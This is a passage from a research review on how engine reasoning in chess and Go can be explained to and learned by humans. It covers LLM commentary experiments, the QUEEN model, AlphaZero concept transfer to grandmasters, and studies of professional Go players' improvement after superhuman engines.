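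The reader plays the puzzle with the description on the screen. In the simple version of the test, the opponent always makes the reply that Stockfish ranks first. In the harder version, the researchers look at up to three replies at each turn and continue with the one that the reader handles worst. They convert Stockfish's evaluation of the final position into a probability of winning,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368·c)),

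where c is the reader's advantage in hundredths of a pawn. An advantage of three pawns gives a score of about 0.75.

Thirty university students each played 30 puzzles from a children's book on tactics. They had no description for ten puzzles, the book's solution for another ten, and a description by OpenAI's o3 model for the rest.

| Opponent's replies considered | No description | Book's solution | o3's description | Perfect play |
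|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.722 |
| Up to three | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.722 |

Both o3's descriptions and the book's solutions helped. Against a single reply, o3's descriptions closed 56% of the gap between unaided and perfect play, but against several replies they closed only 27%. The book's solutions did slightly worse than o3's descriptions against a single reply and slightly better against several. This reversal may be due to chance, because the differences are only 0.02 to 0.03 and individual scores typically varied by about 0.13.

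In both tests, o3 itself played the puzzles better with its own descriptions than with the book's, and in the simple test it played perfectly. A developer who used o3 as a stand-in for human readers would have overestimated how useful its descriptions are to people.

In one puzzle, White's queen captures a knight on d5. The book explains that this sacrifice is temporary because a knight fork wins the queen back. o3 recommended the same capture and mentioned the fork, but it called the knight on d5 a pawn. A student who followed this advice would have played the right move, so the score alone wouldn't have revealed the error.

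The test also can't show that a student understood the reason for a move, because the descriptions listed the moves to play and stayed on the screen throughout. To find out whether the students had learned a reason they could use again, the researchers would have to give them new positions without any text.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether a player can use concept words alone, such as "fork" or "discovered attack". In this test, the players were language models solving 100 Lichess puzzles. o3 scored 0.622 without help, 0.611 with the right concept words, 0.813 with one of its own descriptions of Stockfish's tree, and 0.851 with the tree itself. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, gained more from the words, improving from 0.195 to 0.320, but reached 0.580 with o3's description. When o3 had to write advice from the concept words alone, it sometimes made up the moves. In one puzzle, it suggested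 a queen capture when the only legal capture was with the king.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that concepts made GPT-4o's commentary much more accurate. GPT-4o already had the move and only had to make a true comment about it, which is much easier than using the word "fork" to find a move.

### A language model that plays and explains

A commentator's reasons would be more convincing if the commentator could also play well. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built such a system, called QUEEN, by joining a Leela network to a small language model with 3 billion weights. Sixteen connecting blocks let the language model use activations from all of Leela's layers.

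Training at first changed only these connections and some new symbols for pieces and squares. It used questions with exact answers, such as which pieces attack a square, first about the current position and later about the position after up to eight further moves. The whole language model then learned what an explanation looks like from about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6-Sol, a much larger OpenAI model. At that stage, QUEEN's first move avoided a serious mistake in 73.9% of test puzzles. A version that received a written list of the pieces instead of Leela's activations did so in 9.7%.

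Seven rounds of self-improvement followed, in a process modelled on AlphaZero's training:

1. QUEEN names three promising moves in a position.
2. It writes an explanation of each of the three positions that result.
3. Another language model merges these into one explanation of the original position, under instructions to add nothing of its own.
4. Stockfish compares the new main line with QUEEN's earlier one at the point where they first differ, and the program discards the new explanation if its move there is worse.
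5. QUEEN trains on the explanations that remain, so that it can produce in one attempt what previously took several.

QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on Lichess's scale, where the median grandmaster's blitz rating is 2730. In the same test, GPT-5.6-Sol reached 2071, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201, and C1 lost every game. Each system played only 32 games, so the ratings are uncertain by at least 100 points either way, but QUEEN led the other language models by far more than that.

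QUEEN's explanations are weaker than its play. GPT-5.6-Sol graded them from 1 to 5, with access to Stockfish's analysis. QUEEN and GPT-5.6-Sol both scored 3.51 for the moves and variations they discussed. For conceptual coherence, which covers the correct use of ideas such as forks and outposts, QUEEN scored 2.76, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.30 and GPT-5.6-Sol 3.61. In the grading instructions, a 2 means that most concepts are wrong, and a 3 means that the explanation is generally correct but contains serious errors. GPT-5.6-Sol may have favoured its own style, although it also ranked Gemini well above QUEEN.

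In one published example of the problem, QUEEN recommends a sensible queen move but also describes Black's knight on f8 as "still on its starting square". This is a basic error, because Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that false ideas can survive each merge and pass into the next round. Stockfish checks the moves in every round, but nothing comparable checks the explanations. The training therefore selects for good moves and keeps whatever reasons come with them. A claim checker like ACT-Eval could remove some of the false statements before each round, though it would help less with explanations that are true but irrelevant.

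### Whose move QUEEN explains

Bhaskar and colleagues worried that QUEEN might recover Leela's preferred move from the activations and then invent a reason for it. To test this, they selected 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were nearly as good as the best one. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of these positions, and a move outside Leela's top five in 14.7%. They take this as a sign that QUEEN uses Leela's activations to choose its own move, rather than just inventing a reason for Leela's.

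The result counts against simple copying, but a system can choose its own move and still invent the reason. In the published example, QUEEN describes the position in one paragraph, announces the best move, and only then compares it with the alternatives. A language model writes its text in order, so the comparison can't have influenced the move already announced. Some of the disagreement may also be arbitrary, as it seemed to be when AlphaZero networks with different starting weights differed on the Berlin defence. A more direct test would alter the description of the position and record whether QUEEN recommends a different move.

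The disagreement also means that QUEEN explains its own moves rather than Leela's. Someone who wants to know why Leela chose a move would often get an argument for a different one, though the 53.8% figure would presumably be much lower in positions with only one good move. Even when both choose the same move, their reasons may differ. This matters little to a student, but it makes QUEEN's explanations a poor guide to when Leela can be relied on.

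### What remains when the move is hidden

If an explanation gives a real reason for a move, a reader should be able to work out the move from it, or at least narrow it down. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested this with explanations that GPT-4.1-mini had written for endgame puzzles. Parfenova gave other language models the position and the explanation and had them predict GPT-4.1-mini's move.

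Llama-3.3-70B guessed correctly 4.7% of the time from the position alone and 68.0% of the time with the full explanation. When Parfenova removed the names of the moves from the explanation, the model guessed correctly 7.3% of the time. Qwen3-32B's results, in the same order, were 0.7%, 73.7% and 2.0%. The reasons in the explanations added very little useful information beyond the move itself.

The guessers played so badly, however, that they might have missed a good hint. Hiding the moves can also make a good explanation worse, since it is hard to describe a fork without naming the squares involved. But in a related test, unrelated explanations did lead a model away from the right move. Qwen2.5-32B ranked every legal move in 50 of the puzzles. The correct move was among its top three in 42% of them when it saw only the position, and in 26% when it also saw a short explanation written for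 a different puzzle.

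## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters

Chess coaches often teach an idea by setting several puzzles that share it, with no need to explain it in words. An engine could teach this way too, which would avoid the errors language models make when they describe its moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that people don't have, and tested whether four of the world's best players could learn them from solved positions.

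### Machine-only knowledge

Schut and colleagues write M for all the knowledge encoded in a machine and H for all human knowledge. The overlap, M∩H, includes ideas such as king safety, which researchers had already found in AlphaZero using probes. H−M is the knowledge only people have. M−H is the knowledge found only in the machine, and their main example of it is AlphaGo's move 37.

An engine may be superhuman because it calculates more, because it reasons about familiar ideas in new ways, or because it uses ideas no human knows. Schut and colleagues count only the last two as superhuman knowledge. In practice, better knowledge is hard to distinguish from better calculation, since a grandmaster can know an idea well and still miss a move that depends on it by not calculating far enough.

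"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" gives initial evidence that M−H, the knowledge AlphaZero has and humans lack, isn't empty. It runs positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and counts how many independent directions the activations cover. In the last block of the main network, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In a late layer of the policy part, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. On the raw board input, the human games covered slightly more, 730 to 728, so AlphaZero's games weren't more varied to begin with.

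This is weak evidence about what grandmasters know. A direction may be missing from their games because they don't know the idea, because they know it and avoid it, or because the positions it applies to rarely arise in games between people. Still, the counts gave the researchers a reason to concentrate on those two layers.

### Separating a good plan from a weaker one

A probe needs labelled positions to learn a concept, and these don't exist for a concept nobody has named. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search instead of labels. For each position, the search produces the line AlphaZero selects and others it explored but rejected. If a concept guides this choice, something in the activations should be consistently higher along the chosen line.

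They looked for a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer, that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T.

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the same for a weaker line, and T is the length of the lines. As in the earlier probes, keeping ‖v‖₁ small pushes most of the weights to zero. The result is a direction that uses few activations and scores the good plan at least as high as the bad one at every step. (A list of zeros would also satisfy the conditions as printed, so a working version must require some minimum gap.)

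Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) in the chosen line and (0.3, 0.2, 0.7) in the weaker one. The weights (1, 0, 0) separate the two lines using only the first activation, since 0.9 is greater than 0.3.

The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added weaker lines that branch off from the chosen one after one or more moves, because with 16,384 activations, many directions would separate a single pair of short lines by accident.

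To find advanced ideas, "Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" compared two late versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, a gap that gives the stronger one an expected score of about 61%. It kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions chose different moves.

### Two filters

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each candidate direction, the researchers collected "prototypes", other positions in which the same direction separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a weaker one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained this student to copy the final version's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

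After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Because any lessons from a stronger player might help, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. They improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

When tested on random positions, students trained on prototypes also did better than students trained on random positions. The prototypes may therefore have been better lessons in general, as well as conveying a particular idea. The published example used a student from 16,000 training steps, a stage at which Kramnik thought AlphaZero had only a crude grasp of material. A student at that level could learn a great deal from the prototypes without learning the advanced idea in them.

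The second filter tested whether a concept was new to people. The researchers summarised the activations from human games as a set of basic directions h₁, h₂ and so on, and those from AlphaZero's games as a₁, a₂ and so on. They then measured how well each set could reproduce v:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²,

where β and γ are the weights that give the best fit. The score is positive if AlphaZero's games reproduce the concept better than human games do. The researchers kept a concept only if its score stayed positive however many basic directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates passed both filters.

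The novelty score has the same weakness as the count of directions. It compares how AlphaZero's own network represents the positions that people and AlphaZero reach in their games, so it does not directly measure what a grandmaster knows.

### Four grandmasters

All four players were current or former world champions in some form of chess. A Lichess blog post, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues published the scores without saying whose they were.

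Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and no two players had the same set of concepts. In the first phase, they chose a move in each position and described their thinking. In the second, they saw the same positions with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly split the puzzles between the first and third phases and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

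| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published gain for the fourth player is 6%, which fits 7 correct answers out of 16 rather than out of 15. Either way, all four players improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving almost half.

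Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant, but that standard error is too small for their own counts. A total gain of 11 puzzles, spread over 8 rises and 2 falls, implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain could still be significant with that figure, but a simpler test gives weaker evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would go the same way about 11% of the time.

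The players' comments suggest that the puzzles were hard even for them. They called the positions "very complicated" and some of AlphaZero's ideas "something new" or "not natural".

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one first-phase puzzle, a grandmaster playing White chose to move the bishop to e3 (9.Be3), a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero preferred 9.Bg5. Black can then drive the bishop away by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop goes to e3. This leads to the same position as 9.Be3, also with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

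AlphaZero's line shows why Black's pawn on h6 matters. With the bishop on e3, Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes the pawn that recaptured there. Black then moves a knight to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, which are worth less by the usual count. White still stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. Schut and colleagues say White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

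This is a good explanation by the standards used for people. It identifies one feature of the position and what would change without it, which anyone with an engine can check by moving the pawn back. It also uses only familiar ideas, since players have long known about provoking pawn weaknesses and sacrificing queens.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* treats this as a reason for doubt. Its author suggests that people often know the relevant concept and even notice it in the position, but reject the move because they miss something later in the line. White's decision to give up the queen would be easy to miss. If that happened here, the grandmaster needed deeper calculation rather than a new concept, and Schut and colleagues had meant to exclude advantages that come from calculating more deeply.

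The researchers make a fairly modest claim about what is new. They think AlphaZero combines known ideas in situations where people wouldn't consider them, partly because it gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. In another puzzle, most players would continue an attack on Black's king by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 and slowly moves its pieces to the other side, which is the only way to keep its advantage. Knowing when to use a familiar idea is real knowledge, and a player could learn it from examples, but we can't tell from the improvement in scores whether these players did.

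### Other reasons for better scores

The trial with grandmasters had no control group, even though the researchers had compared their student networks with others trained on random positions. Without a similar comparison, readers can't distinguish learning a concept from the effects of practice, getting used to the format or seeing AlphaZero's play in general.

The second set of puzzles may have been easier. The researchers split the puzzles at random, but with only four per concept in each phase, this could easily have happened by chance for some concepts. Schut and colleagues call the work a "preliminary human study" and a proof of concept, and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

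The players may also have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players routinely look for hidden ideas and so are less likely than weaker players to be influenced this way. That is plausible, but the players' first-phase scores count against it. They matched AlphaZero in only a quarter of the puzzles, and one of them chose the natural move in the bishop example. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, even a world champion would have good reason to look harder at moves they would normally reject.

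Another problem is that using AlphaZero's move as the answer key measures agreement with AlphaZero, which isn't always the same as playing well. In the Ruy Lopez, AlphaZero networks trained in the same way favored different replies that were equally good. A player who learned to favor the same moves as one network would score higher without becoming stronger. This can't explain success in puzzles with only one good move, but the results don't show how many of those puzzles there were.

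### Concepts without names

A second puzzle is supposed to show the same concept as the bishop puzzle. In it, White makes a quiet queen move to d2, and five moves later AlphaZero's line includes a pawn move in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the shared concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals, often by placing pieces better. This description would fit a large share of good chess, and they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common.

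The researchers also compared the concept with known ones, using their directions in AlphaZero's activations and how often they occur together, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links give some idea of where the concept applies, but not enough for a player to decide whether it applies in a new position. The grandmaster who studied it still improved from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4, so either they learned something nobody has put into words or the improvement had another cause.

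Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, instead accepted only ideas that can be stated exactly. They had language models write short programs that check a position for some feature, such as a dangerous passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop). They kept a feature if it occurred more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. To explain why one move is better than another, they chose features that tend to appear after the better move but not after the other.

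Their test catches descriptions that fit only by accident. A feature had to be present in new positions that follow from the better move, absent from those that follow from the worse one, and absent from "nearby negatives", where a later mistake loses the advantage. The score was the lowest accuracy across these three groups. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1% when asked directly for explanations and 29.6% with the new method, the best result of the eight models tested. Many of its direct answers described superficial details, such as which squares the queens were on.

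Fifteen titled players preferred the new method's explanations in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, though the margin of error includes 50%. Most of the features were well known, including extra material and the bishop pair, but a few were strange, such as one that counted material only in a block of squares around the centre. Press and Golubev don't look at an engine's activations or try to reproduce its reasoning, so their method can't show whether AlphaZero uses any of these ideas. But a vague description like the one for the bishop puzzle would have to be made much more precise before their method could even test it.

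### A trial that could settle the question

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the grandmaster trial. Schut and colleagues published every puzzle they used, but they can't share AlphaZero's code or games, or the individual players' answers. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends their search for concepts to Leela Chess Zero, whose network is public, and comes with its own code. This removes one obstacle to repeating the trial, but the paper covers finding and interpreting concepts, not teaching them.

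A convincing trial would randomly assign players to three groups. The first would study solved examples of one concept, the second would study equally surprising AlphaZero moves that don't share a concept, and the third would practise without seeing solutions. All the players would then solve new puzzles for the taught concept and for others. These puzzles would be mixed with ordinary positions in which the natural move is best and with nearby negatives like those of Press and Golubev.

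If players had learned the concept, the first group should improve most on that concept and should stop playing the move typical of it in positions where the reason for the move is gone. If they had only learned to expect odd moves, the second group would do just as well, and both groups would start making mistakes in the ordinary positions. A separate engine should score the answers by how much they worsen the position, so that a good alternative to AlphaZero's move isn't counted as a failure.

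Such a trial needs far more than four players. Suppose half of the 22-point rise came from the concepts, so that the second group reached 36% and the first 47%. Researchers would need about 310 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which means 26 players per group solving 12 puzzles each. They would need more if the players differed much in strength. There are too few world champions for this, but enough grandmasters. Schut and colleagues chose the very best players because they expected that only they could learn such ideas, so a failure with weaker players wouldn't completely settle the matter.

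Controlled trials of chess training are possible. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes one in which learners who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked learned less than half as much as those whose help the system regulated. Schut and colleagues suggest letting grandmasters question AlphaZero freely about moves it rejected. That might help them find out why a move fails, but a trial should check that it doesn't replace their own thinking.

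Researchers could also ask the players to teach someone else. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) points out that a machine's discovery can enter human culture only if people can learn it and pass it on. If a second player improved after lessons from the first, without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, that would be strong evidence that the first had grasped something they could use and share.

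### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide up the world differently and need new words to communicate. They cite the grandmaster trial, which Kim also worked on, as evidence that AlphaZero's concepts were "alien, but learnable", but the trial can't support a claim that strong.

They say a good new word is general enough to use often but specific enough to be informative. A full record of a network's calculation is too detailed, and "AlphaZero readily gives up material" is too broad. Chess players already have words at a useful level, such as "fork" and "pin". A new word would also discourage researchers from assuming that a machine's concept matches the human one it resembles. If a direction in a network roughly tracks king safety, calling it "king safety" hides the cases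 where the two differ.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if existing ones can be combined to describe anything, because the descriptions would be too long to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument for naming an idea that people already understand. It is less helpful for AlphaZero's bishop puzzle, where a name would only label the problem until someone could say, or learn from examples, where the name applies.

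They experimented on language models instead of chess engines, adding a new word to a model and adjusting only the numbers that represent that word. In one experiment, the word stood for answers that the model rated highly. When asked for an "extremely" good answer in this sense, the model produced answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for the opposite. The difference is small, and although it shows that the model could use the word, it doesn't show that people had learned what the word meant.

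In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then asked a model to explain its new words in English. They trained words for seven simple properties, such as flattery or short answers, and measured how far each word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards its training examples. The words closed 92% of the gap on average, and the model's own descriptions, used in place of the words, closed 83%. The model had never trained on such descriptions, so this is encouraging evidence that a model can sometimes describe what a concept means to it.

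A description that works for a machine may not work for people. Researchers trained a word to make a model answer in a single sentence, and the model offered "lack" as a synonym. The synonym makes little sense to a person, but asking the model for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different and larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms".

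They could recognise the problem because they already knew that the word meant brevity. If only AlphaZero has a concept, nobody has a right answer to check the description against. Another program might even play better after reading the description while a grandmaster learned nothing from it. A name for one of AlphaZero's concepts would therefore need to be tested with people. Players who had learned it separately would have to agree on which new positions it fits and play those positions better.

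## What players of chess and Go have learned from engines

The grandmaster trial involved only four players, but professionals around the world now train with engines, and databases record their games. Researchers have used these records to check whether whole communities of players improved once strong engines became available, and in Go they did. It is harder to tell whether the players understand the engines' moves, because a player who has memorised a good move plays it as well as one who knows the reason for it.

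### What memory can't explain

Memorised moves help a player only while the game follows them. If professionals had just copied engines, their play should have improved in the opening but not later in the game, or in positions that nobody could have prepared for. As with the grandmasters, players who have understood the reason for a move should also be able to teach it.

Someone who has studied thousands of engine games may recognise good moves in unfamiliar positions but be unable to teach others, because they can't say what makes the moves good. Chick sexers before 1987 could reportedly tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. The player would still have some degree of comprehension, provided they choose differently when the reason for a move no longer applies.

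### Seventy years of professional Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game and used KataGo as the judge:

quality = 100 − (w_engine − w_player),

where w is KataGo's estimate, in per cent, of the chance of winning after its own best move or after the player's. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance and the player's move 52%, the score is 97. Quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and superhuman programs became available.

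Professionals also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. The researchers identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in earlier records. Before the engines, these new moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than familiar moves at the same stage. Familiar moves then improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points.

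In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023), Choi, Kang and colleagues compared professional Go players' moves before and after February 2017, when Leela became the first publicly available engine to surpass the best professionals. They used its successor, Leela Zero, to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's release, a professional's move gave a chance of winning that was on average 2.47 percentage points lower than the engine's best move. Afterwards, this gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or roughly 30%. Serious errors, which reduced a player's chance of winning by at least 10 points, became about a third less common.

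As in the grandmaster trial, the scores may partly measure agreement with an engine rather than better play. But that makes it hard to explain the fall in serious errors or the results against other people. Players under 27 improved more than older players, and their share of wins against older players rose from 53.1% in 2015–2016 to 58.5% in 2017–2019. The researchers attributed only about a fifth of the younger players' extra success to move quality, so better opening moves probably weren't the main cause.

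There is good evidence that engines caused the improvement in opening play. Professionals in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where engines attracted less interest. Nothing similar happened after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a Go program far below professional level. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) uses 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals to separate the effects of AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 from those of the release of open-source engines in October 2017. The players came closer to the engine's standard only after the second event, when they could examine an engine's analysis and not just AlphaGo's moves.

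That analysis contains no reasons in words, but a player can try another move and see how the estimate changes, or move a stone and run the analysis again. This can show players what a good move depends on, though they can also use the engine just to collect moves.

Weaker professionals gained slightly more than the best ones. Move quality improved by up to 49.3% among the lowest-ranked players and 44.8% in the top tenth. These figures don't show that ordinary professionals overtook former champions. Karlsson claimed in an essay that the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest players before AI, but a reader replied that the paper behind the claim made no such comparison. A similar gap narrowed in shogi. *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity* (2022) treats an early professional debut as a sign of natural talent, and reports that debut age affected win rates less in 2013–2019,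 as engines spread, than in earlier periods.

### Whether the professionals only memorised

Shin and colleagues argue that memorization can't explain all of the improvement. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, and the other 60% also got better after 2016. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games had reached an unprecedented sequence by move 21. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line also improved.

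These results suggest that players do more than recite a single memorized line, but they could still be relying on memory in other ways. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, or another engine's first. A position can also be new as a whole even if every corner is familiar, and four corner sequences of eight moves each make up 32 moves. A professional who studies a corner with an engine will probably also study the opponent's likely mistakes.

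The researchers also checked whether the players' new moves came from engines. They added 600,000 engine moves to the records, as if someone had played them just before 2016, and the rise in novelty hardly changed. But 600,000 moves amount to only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, a small sample of what professionals could have seen in training.

Later moves would provide better evidence, since the Korean professionals' games lasted 216 moves on average. Choi and colleagues extended their comparison of younger and older players to move 180. The younger players' extra gain was 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 over the first 180. If the two figures are comparable, the average for moves 31 to 180 was

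(180 × 0.050 − 30 × 0.203) / 150 ≈ 0.02,

about a tenth of the figure for the opening. This is a rough estimate, because some games end before move 180. It also compares two groups that both used engines, so the total gain after the opening could be larger. The researchers suggest that players had most to learn in the opening, where there are too many possibilities to calculate. That is plausible, but memorisation would produce the same pattern.

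Having more time to think could also explain better play later in the game, without any gain in understanding. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *The dual edges of AI* that professionals now spend less time on standard corner sequences and more on the later stages, after their preparation ends.

News reports make professional Go training sound like pure copying. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals practise daily by replicating engine moves, and the top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, matches AI's choices more than 37% of the time. That percentage is weak evidence of copying, because Shin and colleagues measured a 40% match across 71 years of games, and superhuman engines didn't exist for most of those years. However, their figure covers only openings.

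Shin Jinseo's 2026 win over KataGo is more impressive. In *Go Lives*, Lantz describes the two-stone handicap as worth roughly one extra move, so Shin had to protect a small lead against a much stronger opponent long after any preparation had run out. Nobody can say how much of that ability came from engines, because no professional played such a match before training with them.

### Better corner play with less variety

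Go players learn standard corner sequences, called joseki, that give both sides a fair result. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver recalls that AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, rediscovered the human sequences during 40 days of training. It then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals adopted as new standards.

*The dual edges of AI* draws on nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. It defines a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner and measures how often players used each one.

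| Corner patterns | Before engines | After engines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pattern that became most common | Almost 0% | Up to 18.7% |
| Share of the year's four most common patterns | 8–13% | Up to 37% |
| Concentration index | About 0.005 | About 0.05 |
| Share of 2021's top ten patterns, highest-ranked tenth of players | 4.0% (2003) | 66.8% (2021) |
| Share of 2021's top ten patterns, lowest-ranked tenth of players | 2.5% (2003) | 52.6% (2021) |

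The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns. If n patterns are equally common, it equals 1/n, so the change is like going from 200 equally common patterns to 20. The new patterns also give the two sides more equal chances than the old ones did, according to an engine's estimates.

This loss of variety is compatible with the rise in novelty, because players can abandon old sequences and still converge on the same replacements. For a few years, whole-board combinations of the new corner patterns would be new because nobody had used those patterns before. Some of the measured novelty may therefore come from professionals all following the same change in fashion.

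The researchers think the strongest players adopted the new patterns most because they were better able to understand why the patterns work. The data can't confirm this, since the strongest players may instead prepare more thoroughly or face opponents who punish an inferior sequence. Players settling on the same pattern would be a sign of understanding if that pattern were clearly best and everyone could see why, but if several patterns are almost equally good, players who knew this would have little reason to choose the same one.

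Go openings were becoming less varied long before engines arrived. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers more than 118,000 games from over four centuries. According to The Fight to Spread Life's *Four Centuries of Go*, which summarises the results, the diversity of strategies peaked in Japan's imperial era, and openings became less varied as the game grew popular around the world. Players can thus converge without an engine to copy, presumably because they see more of each other's games. But corner patterns had been stable for more than a decade before 2017, so the older trend can't explain the sudden change.

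### More unresolved positions at once

A change in middlegame play would be better evidence of learning, because hardly anyone can memorise middlegame positions. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much the unsettled parts of a position depend on one another. They divided the board into groups of stones and contested areas, and had KataGo estimate who would end up owning each point. They then placed a stone on a random empty point, recorded how the estimates changed, and repeated this many times. Two parts of the board have a strong link if they are close together and their estimates consistently change together, in the same or opposite directions. Groups with few liberties also have stronger links to each other.

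The researchers put the strengths of all the links in a square table and use its largest eigenvalue as a measure of "strategic tension". The tension is high when many parts of the board strongly affect each other. For example, four groups have a tension of 0.6 if each is linked to all the others with a strength of 0.2, but only 0.2 if they form two separate pairs with links of the same strength.

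Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games from each four-year period. The total was fairly steady until 2008, then rose to a peak in 2016–2019 and settled above its old level. Tension is highest in the middle of a game, well after the memorised sequences end, so professionals seem to have changed more than their openings.

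The date of the first rise is a problem for the claim in the paper's title. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the rise coincided with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs played like amateurs, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement after Crazy Stone's 2015 release. Something else probably started the trend. The peak just after AlphaGo suggests that superhuman engines added to the trend, but a dozen four-year averages can't show by how much.

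Beginners' games have far more tension than professionals' games, because beginners start many small fights and leave them unsettled, so higher tension doesn't necessarily mean better play. Cerioli and colleagues argue that modern professionals coordinate fights across the board, and they found that recent games resemble engine games more closely in the number of captures and the distance between successive moves. But professionals make more mistakes as the fights accumulate, while the engines' error rates stay low. The study shows that today's players enter more complicated positions, but it doesn't show that they handle them better than earlier professionals would have.

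The measure also depends on KataGo, since a contested area counts as unresolved when KataGo's estimate of who will own it is uncertain. Cerioli and colleagues compared its ownership estimates with Leela Zero's, but the two engines were trained in much the same way and shared a weakness in judging rings of stones. Both may also judge modern positions more accurately than older ones, which look less like the games they trained on. Strong players could check the results independently by marking the unsettled groups in positions from both periods without knowing the dates.

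### Chess computers and prepared openings

Chess players have trained with computers for much longer. In *Training with AI* (2023), Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka followed about 20,000 players between 1970 and 2000. Chess computers became available in Western Europe in 1977 but in the Soviet Union only in 1989, so they could compare players with and without access. According to Choi and colleagues' summary of the results, access to the computers improved only players who were weaker than the machines.

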